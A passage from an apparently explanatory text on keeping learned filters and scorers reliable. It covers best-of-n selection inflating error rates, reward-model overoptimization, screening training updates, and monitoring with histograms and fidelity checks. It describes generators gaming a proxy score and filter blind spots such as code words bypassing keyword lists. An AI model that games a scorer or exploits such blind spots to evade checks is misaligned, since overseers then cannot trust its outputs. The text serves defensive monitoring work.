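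Balaji measured the effect on real solutions by using the scorer to choose among up to 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. The cut-off was based on solutions that had not been selected this way. The table shows the error rate among accepted solutions as a multiple of the promised limit.

| Model and scorer | One solution | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, internal activations | 0.87 | 1.52 |
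| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, internal activations | 0.70 | 0.69 |

In three of the four cases, selection pushed the error rate from below the limit to above it. With the Qwen3-4B scorer in the first row, the accuracy of the chosen solutions also peaked when there were two to choose from, then fell by about 3 percentage points as more were added. The last scorer was good enough to benefit from more solutions throughout, and the share of wrong answers among its choices fell from about 20% to 12%. The exact multiples are uncertain because the results cover only two models and the procedure issued a guarantee in only 3% to 14% of repeated samples.

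A team can make the guarantee valid again by setting the cut-off on outputs that have gone through the same selection. But in Balaji's tests with 32 solutions to choose from, the system then accepted at most 0.5% of solutions in three of the four cases.

Another option is to select less aggressively. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes an analysis in which the average quality of best-of-*n* outputs may stop improving as *n* grows. A rejection-sampling variant, which accepts or rejects each output individually, reduces the problem.

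### Training a generator on the score

In best-of-*n* selection, the share of the generator's outputs that fool the filter stays fixed at, say, 2 in 1,000. Training the generator to get good scores can raise that share, because each update makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score well by mistake.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), with a design close to distillation. They used a large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to predict its preferences. When they optimized a generator against a small model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's kept rising. A team that tracked only the small model's score would see steady progress and miss the decline. The same pattern appeared with both best-of-*n* selection and reinforcement learning.

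Screening the training signal can limit the harm. Hu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K with an imperfect checker. When they applied every update, 9.1% of the updates pushed the model in the wrong direction, and its final accuracy was 70.5%. Their system, which admitted only 41% of the updates and sent doubtful ones to a second checker, reduced the harmful share to 7.0% and raised accuracy to 74.1%. Admitting the same number of updates at random gave 69.8% accuracy, so the gain came from the choice of updates rather than their number.

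People can also adapt to a filter. In an experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia moved some of them across FineWeb-Edu's cut-off. A publisher who knew this could rewrite pages to get them past the filter. Testing the filter on a sample from before the adaptation cannot measure its effect.

### Score histograms

The easiest way to notice a change is to compare the current distribution of scores with the distribution from when the team tested the filter. This needs no labels, because the student already scores every document. In the running example, a fall in prevalence from 19% to 5% lowers the flagged share from 33.3% to 23.5%. In a batch of 5,000 documents, chance alone would rarely move the flagged share by more than 1.3 points, so a drop of 9.8 points would be obvious.

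A steady score histogram doesn't prove that the filter still works. Suppose prevalence falls to 5% while a new kind of acceptable document raises the false positive rate from 20% to 30%. The filter still flags a third of the documents, but its precision has dropped from 51% to 14%. Changing the rule for which documents are acceptable doesn't alter the histogram at all, and neither do outputs that fool the filter if they score the same as good ones.

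The histogram can also change for harmless reasons, such as a sudden increase in documents that are easy to pass. In very large batches, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so the team should decide in advance how large a difference matters. Also tracking the documents' length, language and source helps explain a change and can reveal a new kind of document that gets ordinary scores.

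### Fresh verdicts from the teacher

The team can also send a random sample of each batch to the teacher and measure fidelity again. At GPT-4o's price for film reviews, 1,000 verdicts cost less than a dollar. This check can catch cases where the student fails on new items but the teacher doesn't. It also catches the student's errors under a new rule, if the team has added that rule to the teacher's prompt.

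A sample of 1,000 items measures a fidelity of 94% to within about 1.5 percentage points. If podcast transcripts make up 1% of the documents and the student gets half of the transcripts wrong, fidelity falls by less than half a point, which the team won't notice. The team should calculate fidelity separately for each source or type of document and sample extra items from any that are new. When a generator or a person may be adapting to the filter, the extra items should come from those that passed, because they include any successful attempts to get past it.

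Fidelity can also fall because the teacher has changed, for example when its provider updates the model. To distinguish this from a change in the inputs, the team can have the teacher judge the same few hundred old documents at every fidelity check. If its answers to those documents change, the drop in fidelity may come from the teacher rather than the student.

Errors that the student and teacher share on the new items still take an audit with gold labels to find.

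### When to retrain

When a team knows about a change in advance, it can react without waiting for a measurement. Hu and colleagues' system requires a new certificate whenever the generator, the checker, the prompt, the input data or the task changes. For a filter, the list would include a new keyword list, teacher or source of documents. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, renewing the certificate every time the generator produced a new round of training samples gave 75.3% accuracy at 1.47 times the basic cost, while renewing it periodically gave 74.9% at 1.25 times.

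Other triggers rely on measurements, such as a fall in fidelity larger than chance would explain. A weekly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm will raise two or three false alarms a year, so it makes sense to test a larger sample before training a new student. Each result should always be compared with the original test rather than the previous week's, because a decline of 0.3 points a week is too small to notice from one week to the next but adds up to more than 15 points in a year.

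If the share of documents that should be removed has changed, the team needs to correct the classifier's scores and perhaps choose a new cut-off. New kinds of document usually require new judgments from the large model and a new classifier trained on them. The training data will contain few examples of what the new classifier has to remove if the team collects those judgments only on documents that passed the old filter.

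All of these checks use only documents that reach the filter. If people start using a code word that isn't on the keyword list, more unwanted documents bypass the filter, while its histogram and fidelity can still look normal. The only easily measured sign may be a fall in the share of documents that match the list, and if the topic is rare, the fall might be too small to notice.
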